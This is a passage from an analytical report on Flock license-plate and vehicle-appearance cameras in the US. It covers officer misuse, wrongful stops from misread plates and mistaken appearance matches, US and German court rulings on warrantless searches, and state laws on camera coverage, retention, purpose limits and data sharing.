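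Federal agencies can legitimately enforce immigration law, and a search that breaks Dayton's policy may be legal for the officer who runs it. The complaint is that residents accepted the cameras on a promise their city couldn't keep. Flock says its customers own the data and decide how to share it. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your* that in August 2026 the company announced that customers would be able to choose which types of offence outside agencies can search for. A city could then block immigration searches, provided the officer states the purpose honestly.

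The best-known abortion case began in May 2025, when an officer in Johnson County, Texas, ran a nationwide search for a woman suspected of ending her own pregnancy. The Institute for Justice says the search covered 83,000 Flock cameras and that her abusive partner had prompted it. The sheriff told 404 Media that her family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. EFF later published records showing that the sheriff's office had opened a "death investigation" over the fetus and had asked prosecutors about charging her. Deputies may also have worried about her, but given these records, her safety was probably not their only concern. A nationwide search also includes cameras in states where abortion is legal.

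The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Wisconsin officer is charged with misconduct over searches for his girlfriend's car. An investigator's affidavit connects the searches with an abortion clinic, and the officer allegedly wanted to know whether she had gone there. A criminal complaint says he admitted the searches and had labelled them "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, the label would have misled anyone reading the log about why he searched.

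Police also logged hundreds of searches connected with protests between December 2024 and October 2025, according to an EFF investigation summarised by the Institute for Justice. Some may have been ordinary police work, such as looking for a driver who had hit a marcher. A log entry that mentions only a protest doesn't show whether the officer suspected the driver of a crime or just wanted to know who attended.

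### Misread plates and faulty hotlists

The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) analyses 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving plate readers led police to innocent people. The camera system misread the plate in about a third of them. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information into the system or misinterpreted its output. Officers pointed guns at people in nearly two thirds of the cases before realising the mistake.

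In Sherwood, Arkansas, a camera misread one digit on an SUV's plate in February 2026, and officers ordered a couple out at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. In Toledo, Ohio, the software misread a 7 as a 2, and officers set a dog on the driver and jailed him for several hours. Comparing the photograph with the wanted number might have caught either error before officers drew their guns.

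Misreadings can make up most of the alerts even when the cameras read nearly every plate correctly. Police in Roseville, California, received 1,427 alerts from Flock over two years for cars supposedly stolen or used in a felony, and the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of cases. If cameras scanned a million plates, 50 of them on a hotlist, software that was 96% accurate would read 48 of the 50 correctly and misread about 40,000 of the others. If one in 500 of those misreadings happened to match a plate on the hotlist, officers would receive 80 false alerts and 48 true ones, so about 63% of the alerts would be wrong.

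A correct reading can also lead to a wrongful stop if the hotlist is wrong. LEX 18's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026) reports that a Milwaukee woman lost two jobs after such a stop. In Colorado, police repeatedly pulled over a driver whose plate officers had mistakenly added to a hotlist. Whoever maintains the list is at fault in these cases, and a more accurate camera would flag the innocent driver more reliably.

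People sometimes disagree about what caused a wrongful stop. Police stopped two motoring journalists in separate incidents in June 2026 while they were test-driving Range Rovers, and the Institute for Justice blames misread plates. A reader commenting on *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) agreed with Flock that the problem was how police had used an alert for a partial plate. A blog comment is weak evidence, but the distinction matters because an alert for a few characters and a make of car can work as intended and still pick out the wrong car.

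### Cars that looked right or were nearby

The clearest case of police mistaking one car for another because of its appearance comes from San Diego. On 26 November 2025, police chased a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking but couldn't read its plate. A Flock camera five miles away photographed a different red Alfa Romeo. According to Times of San Diego, a detective wrote that he "recognized the vehicle" from its red paint and black tinted windows. Officers then found this second car outside a cigar lounge and arrested the three men who had been in it.

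The camera took its picture 23 seconds after officers first tried to stop the suspect's car, so a single car would have had to travel at nearly 800 mph to be in both places. The men's lawyer says the picture was taken before any pursuit began, which conflicts with the 23-second gap. The travel-time checks that researchers use to link sightings would have rejected this match. The carjacking victim then identified one of the men, Hugo Parra, who spent nearly a month in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Parra and the driver have each claimed $1.5 million in damages, and the city has denied the claims.

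The Institute for Justice says the officers relied on Flock's appearance search. If so, the software did roughly what they asked, which was to find a red Alfa Romeo. The detective made the more serious mistake of treating a similar car as the same car, and the victim's identification made the lead look confirmed.

In Lexington, Kentucky, police used Flock to look for a dark Ram 2500 pick-up after a driver reported that one had been involved in a road-rage incident, according to Hughes (2026) in *Flock Cameras Lead Police To Identify Wrong Car In Road Rage Case*. A Flock picture led them to the wrong truck, which belonged to a couple. *Lexington couple questions Flock cameras after lead mismatches their car* (Hogsten, 2026) reports that armed officers surrounded the couple's home at 4 am. An officer knocked with his gun drawn, according to the description of doorbell footage in *Flock search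 that led Lexington police to surround wrong home intensifies debate* (Snyder, 2026). Many trucks fit that description of the pick-up, so a match on colour and model could only have produced candidates. The officers themselves appear to have decided to treat one of them as the right truck.

A correct plate reading can also mislead police if they assume too much from where a car was. A crash in Florida killed three people in October 2025, and a witness blamed a black Dodge Durango. Police used plate readers to trace a black Durango and, six months later, arrested its driver. A camera had recorded her car three miles from the scene two minutes before the crash, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Wrongful hit-and-run arrest*. She would have had to average 90 mph to reach the scene in time, which is possible, so a travel-time check would not necessarily have cleared her.

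The camera correctly recorded a black Durango's plate, location and time, but other witnesses described a different Durango. WKMG's *FHP faces questions over arrest of wrong driver in deadly chain-reaction crash* (2026) reports that an emergency caller that night described a maroon Durango with a plate beginning with 458. The black Durango's driver had spent 13 days in jail by the time a second team of investigators found no crash damage on the car. Police have since charged the driver of a maroon Durango.

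In Atlanta, police cited Flock records that placed doctoral student Ladavius McNair's car in the area of a 2023 shooting, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Clark Atlanta student released from jail*. Police sought arrest warrants only after the victim picked McNair out of a photo line-up, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. The victim began to question that choice at the first court hearing. McNair spent 30 days in jail. His car's presence made a mistaken identification more believable, although many other cars must have been in the area.

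### Why few appearance errors are on record

San Diego and Lexington are the only cases described here in which police appear to have started from a vehicle's appearance alone. Having only two cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because they are harder to spot than misread plates. Anyone can catch a misread plate by comparing the photograph with the number the software produced, but two red Alfa Romeos may look identical in photographs, in which case nobody can tell from the pictures alone that the match is wrong.

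Investigations also tend to leave little evidence of how a car was identified. An officer who searches for a grey hatchback may look through 30 results, reject 29 and keep no note of why. The remaining car's plate leads to a name, and later paperwork may mention only a plate-reader hit, so the driver may never learn that the search began with a colour and a body type. A wrong sighting may also add a false location to somebody's travel history without leading to an arrest, so nobody has a reason to challenge it.

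The Institute for Justice review has no separate category for bad appearance matches. It divides errors into misread plates and mistakes by officers entering or interpreting data, so a bad appearance match falls into the second group. An outsider could count these matches only if police kept a record of every appearance search with its results and the outcome of the case.

### Exposed cameras and shared logins

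People outside the police have also been able to watch some of these cameras. In December 2025, 404 Media reported that at least 60 Flock video cameras, which can follow people and are not plate readers, were streaming on the open internet without a password. Flock said that a misconfiguration had affected a small number of devices and that it had fixed the problem. Earlier that year, WIRED reported a similar problem with Motorola plate readers, which exposed live video and records of passing vehicles. Motorola blamed changes customers had made to their networks.

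Some local governments don't know who owns the cameras on their streets. TechSpot's *Flock faces lawsuit after deputies allegedly used its cameras to retaliate* (2026) mentions a Florida county that discovered 14 unauthorised Flock cameras, 11 of them unclaimed. Officials in Millcreek, Utah, removed a camera from city property because they couldn't find out who had installed it or who could see its pictures, according to the Institute for Justice database.

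Misuse is harder to notice when the login is stolen or borrowed. In Indianapolis, prosecutors charged an officer who had allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Louisville, Kentucky, a detective shared a Flock login with a federal drug agent, against city policy. In both cases, the search log would have listed the searches under the wrong person's name. In Ohio, a former officer received five years' probation after allegedly tampering with Flock data and images. Such tampering could leave an innocent driver with no reliable record of where the car had been.

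Agencies can gain unauthorised access to plate data without anyone stealing a password. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had such access to the city's data. The authorities shut down the cameras and covered them.

### How often misuse happens

The 46 Flock cases in The Philadelphia Inquirer article come to about one in 3,000 of Flock's 140,000 active users. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, calls the number of misuse cases "infinitesimally small". The 46 cases include only officers who were caught and whose cases became public, so the true share is unknown but must be at least that high.

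The Institute for Justice database has since grown to 279 entries. These include misread plates and breaches of data-sharing rules, so the total isn't a count of rogue officers either. Many entries are unproven allegations, and the database leaves out readers on patrol cars. Its compilers are suing two cities over plate readers. Some dates are also wrong. For example, one case appears under December 2025, even though the alleged searches ran from January to August 2026.

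More than a third of the entries are dated August or September 2026. Officers may have misused the system more that summer, but far more people were also looking for misuse. Flock had introduced its optional audit tool in April, drivers were checking their own plates online, and reporters were asking police forces about suspicious searches. Officers also misused other police databases long before Flock existed. The Marshall Project (2026) cites an Associated Press investigation from a decade earlier that found hundreds of cases.

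Audits are also more likely to catch an officer who searches for one plate hundreds of times than one who looks up a neighbour's car once, because a single search looks like any other. The reasons officers enter for their searches rarely help auditors. In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. By August 2026, only about a quarter of Flock's police customers had turned on the audit tool, though the company plans to make it compulsory.

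Wrongful stops are just as hard to count, because a driver released after ten minutes may never complain. The Institute for Justice found only one place that regularly published such errors, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert. That figure is worrying, but it comes from one suburb and can't be generalized to thousands of police forces.

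The known cases show that misuse and wrongful stops happen in many places. To estimate how often, an independent auditor would have to pick searches at random and check each against the investigation meant to justify it. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group obtained the police logs and found that fewer than 3% of searches were linked to a criminal case, so an auditor would have no case file for nearly all of them.

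## Court rulings on whether a search of vehicle records needs a warrant

US courts have nearly always allowed police to look up a car's past movements without a warrant. On 1 October 2026, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled differently and threw out evidence obtained after a plate-reader search. That case and most of the earlier ones concern records tied to a plate number. No court appears to have decided whether police need a warrant to track a car by its appearance alone.

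The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, though there are exceptions, such as emergencies. A judge may grant a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. But these rules apply only if police conduct counts as a "search". Watching traffic from the pavement is not a search. If looking up a car in a database is not a search either, an officer can constitutionally do it out of curiosity, and only statutes and police rules can prevent it.

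Since 1967, courts have mainly asked whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. For cars on public roads, the precedents support both answers.

### One journey or all of them

In United States v. Knotts (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on a public road shows everyone where the car is going. The justices added that different principles might apply if police adopted "dragnet-type" practices.

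In United States v. Jones (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for four weeks. The driver won because attaching the device was a trespass. Five of the nine justices also wrote that tracking a car for that long invades privacy, even if the car stays on public roads.

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court applied that view to phones. Police had obtained records of the masts a robbery suspect's phone had contacted, which gave about 101 locations a day over 127 days. The Court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that obtaining seven days of such records counted as a search. It stressed that the records were cheap to obtain, showed past movements and covered everyone, so police didn't have to choose a suspect in advance.

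In 2021, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit applied Carpenter to cameras. Baltimore police had hired planes that filmed about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day, and kept the pictures for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, but the court held that looking through the pictures was a search because police could follow a dot and work out who it was. The ruling binds federal courts in Virginia but not in Oklahoma.

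### Two hours of phone records

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended *Carpenter* to much shorter periods. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres. Google first gave them an hour of data on 19 unnamed phones, then two hours on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The records were far more detailed than those in *Carpenter*, giving a location accurate to about 20 metres every two minutes.

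The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count as a search. Six justices disagreed, five of them in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. She wrote that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment has never applied only when an intrusion "goes too far". She also thought the two-hour limit made little difference, since police could choose any two hours from a comprehensive database.

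Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but preferred to base it on property rights. He asked why tracking someone digitally for an hour or two should invade privacy when an officer could follow the same person for just as long. Kagan's best answer is that stored records let police wait until a journey is over before choosing whom to track.

The majority opinion doesn't mention plate readers, and both sides can use it. Kagan's comments about short periods and searchable databases help drivers. But the second of her two reasons for not applying Knotts was that the beeper had followed a car only on public roads, whereas a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. A roadside camera is more sophisticated than a beeper, but it also records cars only on the road.

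### Norfolk, January 2026

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its Flock cameras. Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in *Opinion and Order* (2026). Norfolk's 176 cameras stood in 75 clusters, often with several at one junction. The city has roughly 1,700 miles of road, so there was about one cluster for every 23 miles.

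In about four and a half months, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. Judge Davis put this at two or three full plate matches a day for each, even though both cars were among the 5% that the cameras matched most often. When a car appeared more than once in a day, the sightings were typically 45 to 50 minutes and several miles apart. Carpenter's phone had produced 30 to 50 times as many records a day. Davis compared Norfolk's system to Baltimore's aerial pictures covered by a black sheet with 75 holes in it.

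The drivers' experts had shown that computer models could use the sightings to reconstruct a likely route. Davis replied that filling gaps with a model is very different from recording the journey. He reasoned that the Baltimore pictures already contained whole journeys, and police only had to find out who had made them. In Norfolk, police would have to reconstruct most of the journey by other means, such as tailing the driver or collecting doorbell footage.

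This is a fair reading of the precedents, but the distinction may not last. The Shenzhen tests showed that software can already fill many of the gaps left by junctions without cameras, so police may no longer need the labour that Davis treated as separate from the cameras.

Only the experts in the lawsuit had ever looked up either driver's car, so Davis held that the drivers could challenge only the taking and storing of pictures. He noted that pictures nobody looks at reveal no one's movements, but he also considered what a search of the database could show and still ruled for the city. He raised the question of when plate readers might become too intrusive and wrote that "at least in Norfolk, Virginia, the answer is: not today". He said the result might change if there were cameras on one street corner after another.

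### Tulsa County, October 2026

In May 2026, deputy sheriff Freddie Alaniz was parked beside a highway when a Mazda with California plates drove past. He followed it only because of the plates and looked it up in Flock, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026). The results showed a short trip from Oklahoma to the California-Arizona border and back towards Missouri. Alaniz gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search, although he had seen no violation and had no evidence of a crime, according to *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (Reason, 2026).

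Alaniz then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle. Constantin says the stop was for following another car too closely, while Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, mentions a lane change without a signal. After giving Kyle a warning, Alaniz told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. She refused to let him search the car, so he kept her there until a police dog arrived. Officers found methamphetamine.

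Judge Sara Hill held that the stop was lawful but that prolonging it was not. She also held that the Flock search was unconstitutional and excluded all evidence gathered after it began. Alaniz had obtained more than 50 records of the car's movements in several states over a month. Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" because it records every passing car and gives police the results on demand.

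Hill accepted that the cameras reveal less than a phone does. But she rejected the argument that police don't need a warrant because cars travel on public roads, pointing out that phones also move through public places in plain view. As Smalley describes the ruling, police need a warrant for searches that reach back over an extended period. The ruling doesn't settle whether an officer needs a warrant to check if a car passed a particular camera an hour ago.

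### Why the two judges disagreed

| | Schmidt v. Norfolk | United States v. Kyle |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reviewed | Taking and storing pictures, and what a search could reveal | A search that a deputy had made |
| Area | One city of 66 square miles | A national network, with records from several states |
| Period | 21 days | About a month |
| Records per day | 2 to 3 | Just under 2 |
| Chatrie already decided? | No | Yes |
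| Result | Not a search | An unconstitutional search |

The number of sightings doesn't explain the difference. At two or three sightings a day, a search of Norfolk's 21-day database would have returned 42 to 63 records for Schmidt or Arrington, about as many as Alaniz got for Kyle. The Norfolk records were also concentrated in a smaller area and fewer days, so they might have revealed more about a driver's daily habits.

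Geographic reach explains more. Fifty sightings across several states left large gaps, but they showed that Kyle had driven to the California border and come straight back. No police force could have followed her that far without planning it in advance. The slightly longer period probably mattered less, since 21 days is also a long time to follow someone.

It may also have mattered that Alaniz had used the database against someone he had no reason to suspect, while the two drivers in Norfolk could point only to what police might do. Strictly speaking, an officer's motive shouldn't decide whether something is a search, but a judge can more easily see the harm in a search that led to a roadside interrogation.

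Chatrie probably makes the biggest difference. Davis had compared the number of sightings with the number in Carpenter, but admitted he couldn't say how many would be too many. In Chatrie, Kagan later rejected a similar approach to time, partly because police and judges would never know where the limit was. That makes Davis's comparison harder to defend. His ruling could still survive, because Norfolk's cameras missed nearly all of a car's movements, whereas the Google database recorded almost everywhere a phone went.

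Hill's ruling has the opposite weakness, because it stretches "the whole" of someone's movements to cover what 50 locations can reveal. At Carpenter's rate, a month of phone records would contain about 3,000 locations, 60 times as many as Alaniz obtained. Her stronger argument is about the system rather than the records in this case. It monitors everyone, and police can search it for any reason.

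### Flock, its opponents and the appeals

After the Norfolk ruling, Flock Safety's *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026) called it a "clear and definitive legal win". The company also acknowledged that the judge had relied on the number of cameras, the retention period and what the system could do. Its quotation from the ruling misstates the number of camera clusters as 175 instead of 75. Flock had tried to join the case, but Davis refused in May 2025 because the company had waited too long, according to the Institute for Justice (2025).

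Flock says Hill's ruling contradicts the overwhelming weight of authority and expects a higher court to overturn it. Flock is right about the existing rulings. Constantin notes that three other federal courts in Oklahoma had ruled the other way. The day after Hill's order, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution, an outcome Reason describes as far more typical. However, many of the earlier rulings came before Chatrie, so counting them overstates how settled the question is.

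The Institute for Justice, which represents Schmidt and Arrington, appealed to the Fourth Circuit. In *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026), its lawyers Soyfer and Frommer draw three factors from Carpenter: whether the technology lets police deduce private habits, whether it is much cheaper than human surveillance, and whether it can reconstruct the past. The second and third clearly favour the drivers, but they lost on the first because Davis found too few sightings to support such deductions. The lawyers can cite Norfolk's police chief, who said it would be "difficult to drive anywhere of any distance" without passing a camera, according to the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk's License Plate Reader* (2026).

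Soyfer and Frommer also argue that any purposeful investigation counted as a search when the Fourth Amendment was written. Davis had rejected a similar argument because precedent ruled it out. Their definition is also broad, since it would count an officer writing down passing plates as conducting a search.

They filed their brief in April, before the Supreme Court decided Chatrie. Frommer now says the factors in that ruling fit plate readers "to a T". Smalley reports that the appeal was still pending in early October. The Supreme Court sent Chatrie back to the Fourth Circuit, which has to decide whether the warrant for Google's records was valid.

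As of 7 October, the authorities had not said whether they would appeal in the Kyle case. An appeal would go to the Tenth Circuit, which has never ruled on plate-reader searches. It might avoid doing so here, because Hill also found that Alaniz had held Kyle too long, and that could be enough to exclude the drugs. Prosecutors could argue that Alaniz acted in good faith, an exception under which courts sometimes admit evidence from an unconstitutional search.

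### Plates, dents and stickers

Davis cited an Illinois ruling to support the view that plates exist to be read. The ruling held that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in something the law requires to be in plain view. This reasoning doesn't extend to a dent or a roof rack, because no law requires a car to have either.

But Davis also gave the broader reason that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in any visible part of a car's exterior. That includes dents and, even more clearly, bumper stickers, which people put there to be read. A single photograph of a car is therefore unlikely to count as a search, whether police use it to read the plate or examine the paintwork.

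It is harder to decide whether linking many photographs is a search, and the type of identifier matters much less here. Police didn't need to read license plates to track people with the GPS device in Jones or the planes over Baltimore. If police can violate someone's privacy by following a blurred dot, they can presumably do so by following a dented grey hatchback. Other drivers can see a sticker on a car, but they can't learn from it where the car has been for the past month.

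Appearance matching could also weaken the defence that succeeded in Norfolk. The counts for Schmidt and Arrington included only sightings with a complete plate. Their lawyers argued that this made the counts too low, while the city argued that repeated pictures taken seconds apart made them too high. Davis assumed the counts were low but found no evidence that they were far too low. Software that also recognised cars with hidden or blurred plates would add sightings and fill some gaps in the record of a car's movements, though not on roads without cameras.

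The precedents would give police little support if they argued that appearance matches are too unreliable to reveal anyone's movements. Carpenter's records placed his phone only within an area of up to four square miles, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in Chatrie that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds. Errors matter more when police apply for a warrant. A judge would need to know how likely a match is to show the right car, and suppliers do not publish that figure.

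Police have a better argument for searching without a warrant when they don't yet have a particular car in mind. Suppose a detective searches for every grey hatchback with a roof rack that passed a city's cameras on one evening. The results may include only one or two sightings each of 25 cars, far too few to show all of anyone's movements. But the search resembles the one in Chatrie, which also began with a place and a time and included innocent people. A court could reasonably rule either way. It might treat the first list as ordinary police work and require a warrant only when the detective picks one car and asks for its history.

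None of the rulings decides whether police need a warrant to search by a vehicle's appearance rather than its plate. Davis described Flock's Vehicle Fingerprint and noted that Norfolk's officers could search by it, but his analysis of the drivers' movements used only plate matches. Kyle's case began with a plate. *Vehicle Fingerprinting Through Pervasive Camera Surveillance Likely Violates Fourth Amendment, Court Finds* (2025), by the US privacy group EPIC, describes an earlier stage of the Norfolk case, when Davis only allowed the lawsuit to proceed. He later wrote that this had not been a ruling on who was right, though EPIC's headline might suggest otherwise. The ACLU and EFF have at least raised the issue with the Fourth Circuit in the appeal. Their brief, described in the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, points out that the data covers more than the plate.

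### Germany's plate-checking rulings

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court instead starts from the right to informational self-determination, which it recognised in a 1983 ruling on the national census. This right gives people some control over how the state collects and uses data about them. The court first asks whether police have interfered with the right, and then whether a sufficiently clear and proportionate law justifies the interference.

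In 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down laws in two German states that let police scan passing plates and compare them with wanted lists, because the laws were too vague and too broad. But the court said that a scan did not interfere with a driver's rights if the software found no match and deleted the plate immediately and without a trace.

The court abandoned that exception in December 2018, in a case about similar checks in Bavaria. The judges reasoned that police scan the plates of innocent drivers deliberately, because the check works only if it includes everyone. They also held that people should generally be able to travel without the state recording them at will. Every scan is therefore an interference, even if the data is deleted a moment later. The court required a specific reason and a weighty aim for the checks, and it struck down the parts of Bavaria's law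 that fell short. It didn't ban the checks or require a judge to approve each one.

German judges therefore don't have to decide how many sightings it takes to trigger constitutional protection. More sightings and longer storage make the interference more serious and harder to justify. A database like Norfolk's, which keeps every driver's sightings for 21 days, would need a far stronger justification than a scan that leaves no record.

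The German rulings concern plates, but their reasoning would probably cover dents and stickers too. German plates are also meant to be read, but the court still protected drivers because police could use a plate to find out who had been where. Police could do the same with software that tracks a car by its dents, once any camera had read its plate.

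## Statutes, data-protection law and operators' own rules

Legislatures can regulate plate readers without waiting for courts to decide when police need a warrant. At least 16 US states have passed rules for the readers or the data they collect, according to VTDigger, a Vermont news site. Washington, Oregon and Connecticut passed laws in 2026. These rules limit where cameras may record, how long police may keep the records, what police may search for and who else may see them. But each law applies only to the equipment it defines, and some definitions leave out software that recognises cars without reading their plates.

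### Which systems the laws cover

The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* covers cameras and algorithms that turn images of "license plates, vehicles, or a combination of both" into computer-readable data. A feature vector made from a picture of a vehicle is such data, so the law should cover re-identification even if the software never reads a plate. The law also treats a search by "any identifying characteristics of a vehicle" as a query, so an officer looking for a grey hatchback with a roof rack has to follow the same rules as one who types in a plate number.

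Two of the 2026 laws cover other vehicle features as well as plates. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026) covers systems that convert images of plates "or other vehicle characteristics". Connecticut's law covers plates or "vehicle descriptors", according to Chen's summary for the state's legislators, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (2026).

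California's older law, *Civil Code section 1798.90.5*, applies only to systems that read plates. It defines such a system as a searchable database produced by cameras and algorithms that "read and convert images of registration plates". Washington's new law, *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), uses a similar test. Both laws therefore cover Flock's plate readers. Once a system reads plates, they also protect everything else it collects, including photographs and the colour of the car.

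Suppose a city runs re-identification software on its ordinary traffic cameras and never reads a plate. Under these two definitions, that is probably not a plate-reader system, so none of the limits on retention, purpose or sharing would apply. The city could keep the grey hatchback's feature vectors for years and let any agency search them. The record would have no plate number, but an officer could add one by finding a single clear photograph of the same car elsewhere. If the city connected its database to the one holding that photograph, a court might treat the two as one plate-reader system. It would have less reason to if the officer only compared the pictures by eye.

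Washington's legislators closed part of this gap by counting recordings from dashboard and body cameras as plate-reader data if someone makes them searchable by vehicle to track a vehicle's location. The law has no such clause for fixed traffic cameras.

Of these states, New Hampshire has the narrowest definition. The New Hampshire General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device* covers only a plate reader that is mounted on a vehicle, operated by an officer and based on character recognition, so it excludes fixed cameras and appearance matching. A separate New Hampshire law generally forbids the state to use cameras to identify the owner or occupants of a car on a public road. That ban would probably cover some uses of appearance matching.

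### Where cameras may record

A law can prevent the misuse of sightings by forbidding their collection. Washington forbids public agencies to collect plate-reader data at or immediately around schools, courts, places of worship, food banks, and facilities that provide protected health care or handle immigration matters. However, the law defines these facilities as only the buildings and the adjacent car parks that mainly serve them, so a camera two streets away is probably legal, and a pair of such cameras could still reveal a visit.

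Connecticut has a similar rule for fixed readers near clinics that mainly provide gender-affirming care and near organisations that mainly serve immigrants. It does not cover readers on patrol cars. It applies only if the clinic or organisation gives its location to the state council that sets police standards, which some of those most worried about surveillance may not want to do.

Other rules control how an agency starts using cameras. California's *Civil Code section 1798.90.55* requires police to allow public comment at a public meeting before they start, though residents can't veto the plan. Washington agencies have to register their systems with the state attorney general. A complete register would prevent cases like the unclaimed camera in Millcreek, Utah.

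### How long police may keep records

The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* requires police to delete plate records within three minutes. They may keep a record longer if an alert led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast. The law was due to be repealed in January 2027, but *HB1059* (2026), which the governor signed in May, cancelled the repeal.

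Virginia, Washington and Connecticut allow license plate data to be stored for 21 days, and Oregon allows 30. Vermont allows 18 months, according to *Automated license plate recognition systems* in the Vermont Statutes Online. All these laws allow longer storage in some cases, mostly for evidence. California sets no general limit for local police. CalMatters reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required deletion within 60 days, siding with police groups who said it could hinder investigations.

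The table shows roughly how much data each limit leaves for police to search. The figures assume a car that cameras record two or three times a day, as in the Norfolk case, and a network with about 1.75 million reads a day, like Oakland's.

| Limit | Where it applies | Sightings of one car | Reads in the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire | 0 or 1 | 3,600 |
| 7 days | Flock's new default | 14–21 | 12 million |
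| 21 days | Virginia, Washington, Connecticut | 42–63 | 37 million |
| 30 days | Oregon | 60–90 | 52 million |
| 18 months | Vermont | 1,100–1,600 | 960 million |

With a three-minute retention limit, police can still catch a passing car that is on a hotlist, but they can't look up where any other car was yesterday. In the Brown University case, they would have had no past sightings to search. A seven-day limit would have removed the earliest sightings, from nearly two weeks before the shooting.

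The difference between keeping records for 21 days and for 30 matters much less for privacy. Three weeks of records cover 15 working days and three Fridays, which is often enough to show where a driver sleeps, works and worships. Seven days of records may reveal a home and a workplace, but they can't show whether the driver makes the same visit every week.

The ACLU warned Oregon's legislators that 30 days of movements could give a complete picture of someone's life, while police told them that investigations sometimes take longer than that, according to KLCC (2026). Flock's own figures show that most searches without a full plate take place within a week, which supports a shorter period for appearance searches. But the remaining searches may involve some of the most serious cases, which tend to take longest.

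Automatic deletion works even if an officer wants to misuse the data, provided the supplier deletes everything, including copies and anything computed from the pictures. Virginia's retention limit covers all data "collected or generated" by a system, which should include feature vectors. New Hampshire's covers "records of number plates read", which may not include the rest of the picture.

Penalties for keeping data too long also vary. Virginia's sections on criminal penalties and inadmissible evidence cover improper searches and sharing, but not late deletion. In Washington, anyone who deliberately keeps data too long commits a gross misdemeanor.

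### What police may use the data for

Virginia police may search the records for a criminal investigation only if they reasonably suspect that a crime has been committed. They may also search them to find missing or endangered people or to investigate trafficking. Deliberately searching for any other purpose is a misdemeanor, and prosecutors can't use the resulting evidence. The Oklahoma deputy who looked up a Mazda because it had California plates would probably have broken Virginia's law.

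Washington limits criminal searches to felonies and gross misdemeanors, and forbids searches for immigration enforcement. *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (Goldstein-Street, 2026) reports that the law followed concerns that federal immigration authorities were using the readers. Oregon allows more uses, including finding uninsured and unregistered vehicles. New Hampshire lets police identify any vehicle that was near a recent crime and may be connected to it. That could include many innocent drivers, but police have only three minutes of records to search.

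Software can check that an officer entered a reason for a search, but usually not that the reason is true. In June 2025, Flock introduced a tool to block prohibited searches, such as abortion-related searches in Illinois. Officers soon found that the system accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe", according to Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable reasons, but officers could still choose one that wasn't true.

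Vermont's statute makes it harder for officers to lie to get older records. An officer has to send a state analyst a written request with specific facts showing why the data is relevant to an investigation. After six months, the analyst may release the data only under a warrant or, in a pending criminal case, a court order. An officer could still invent the facts, but someone else would read them before the search.

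Several laws also control what officers may do after an alert. In Washington, an officer without independent grounds for a stop must check that the plate on the car matches the plate in the system's photograph, then confirm that the number is in an authorised database. Oregon requires officers to check the plate, the issuing state and the vehicle's other characteristics. Virginia lets them confirm that the plate "or identifying characteristics" match. Matching by characteristics makes sense when nobody knows the car's plate, but if police are looking for a red Alfa Romeo, a different red Alfa Romeo would also pass the check.

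### Sharing California's data

California's law allows police to share plate-reader data only with another "public agency", which it defines as "the state, any city, county" and their agencies and subdivisions. In 2022, Escondido's city attorney argued that this definition includes police in other states, according to inewsource (2025). But "the state" most naturally means California, which would exclude Arizona's state police. Although "any city" could include Phoenix if read alone, it would be odd for the law to include Phoenix's police while excluding Arizona's state police.

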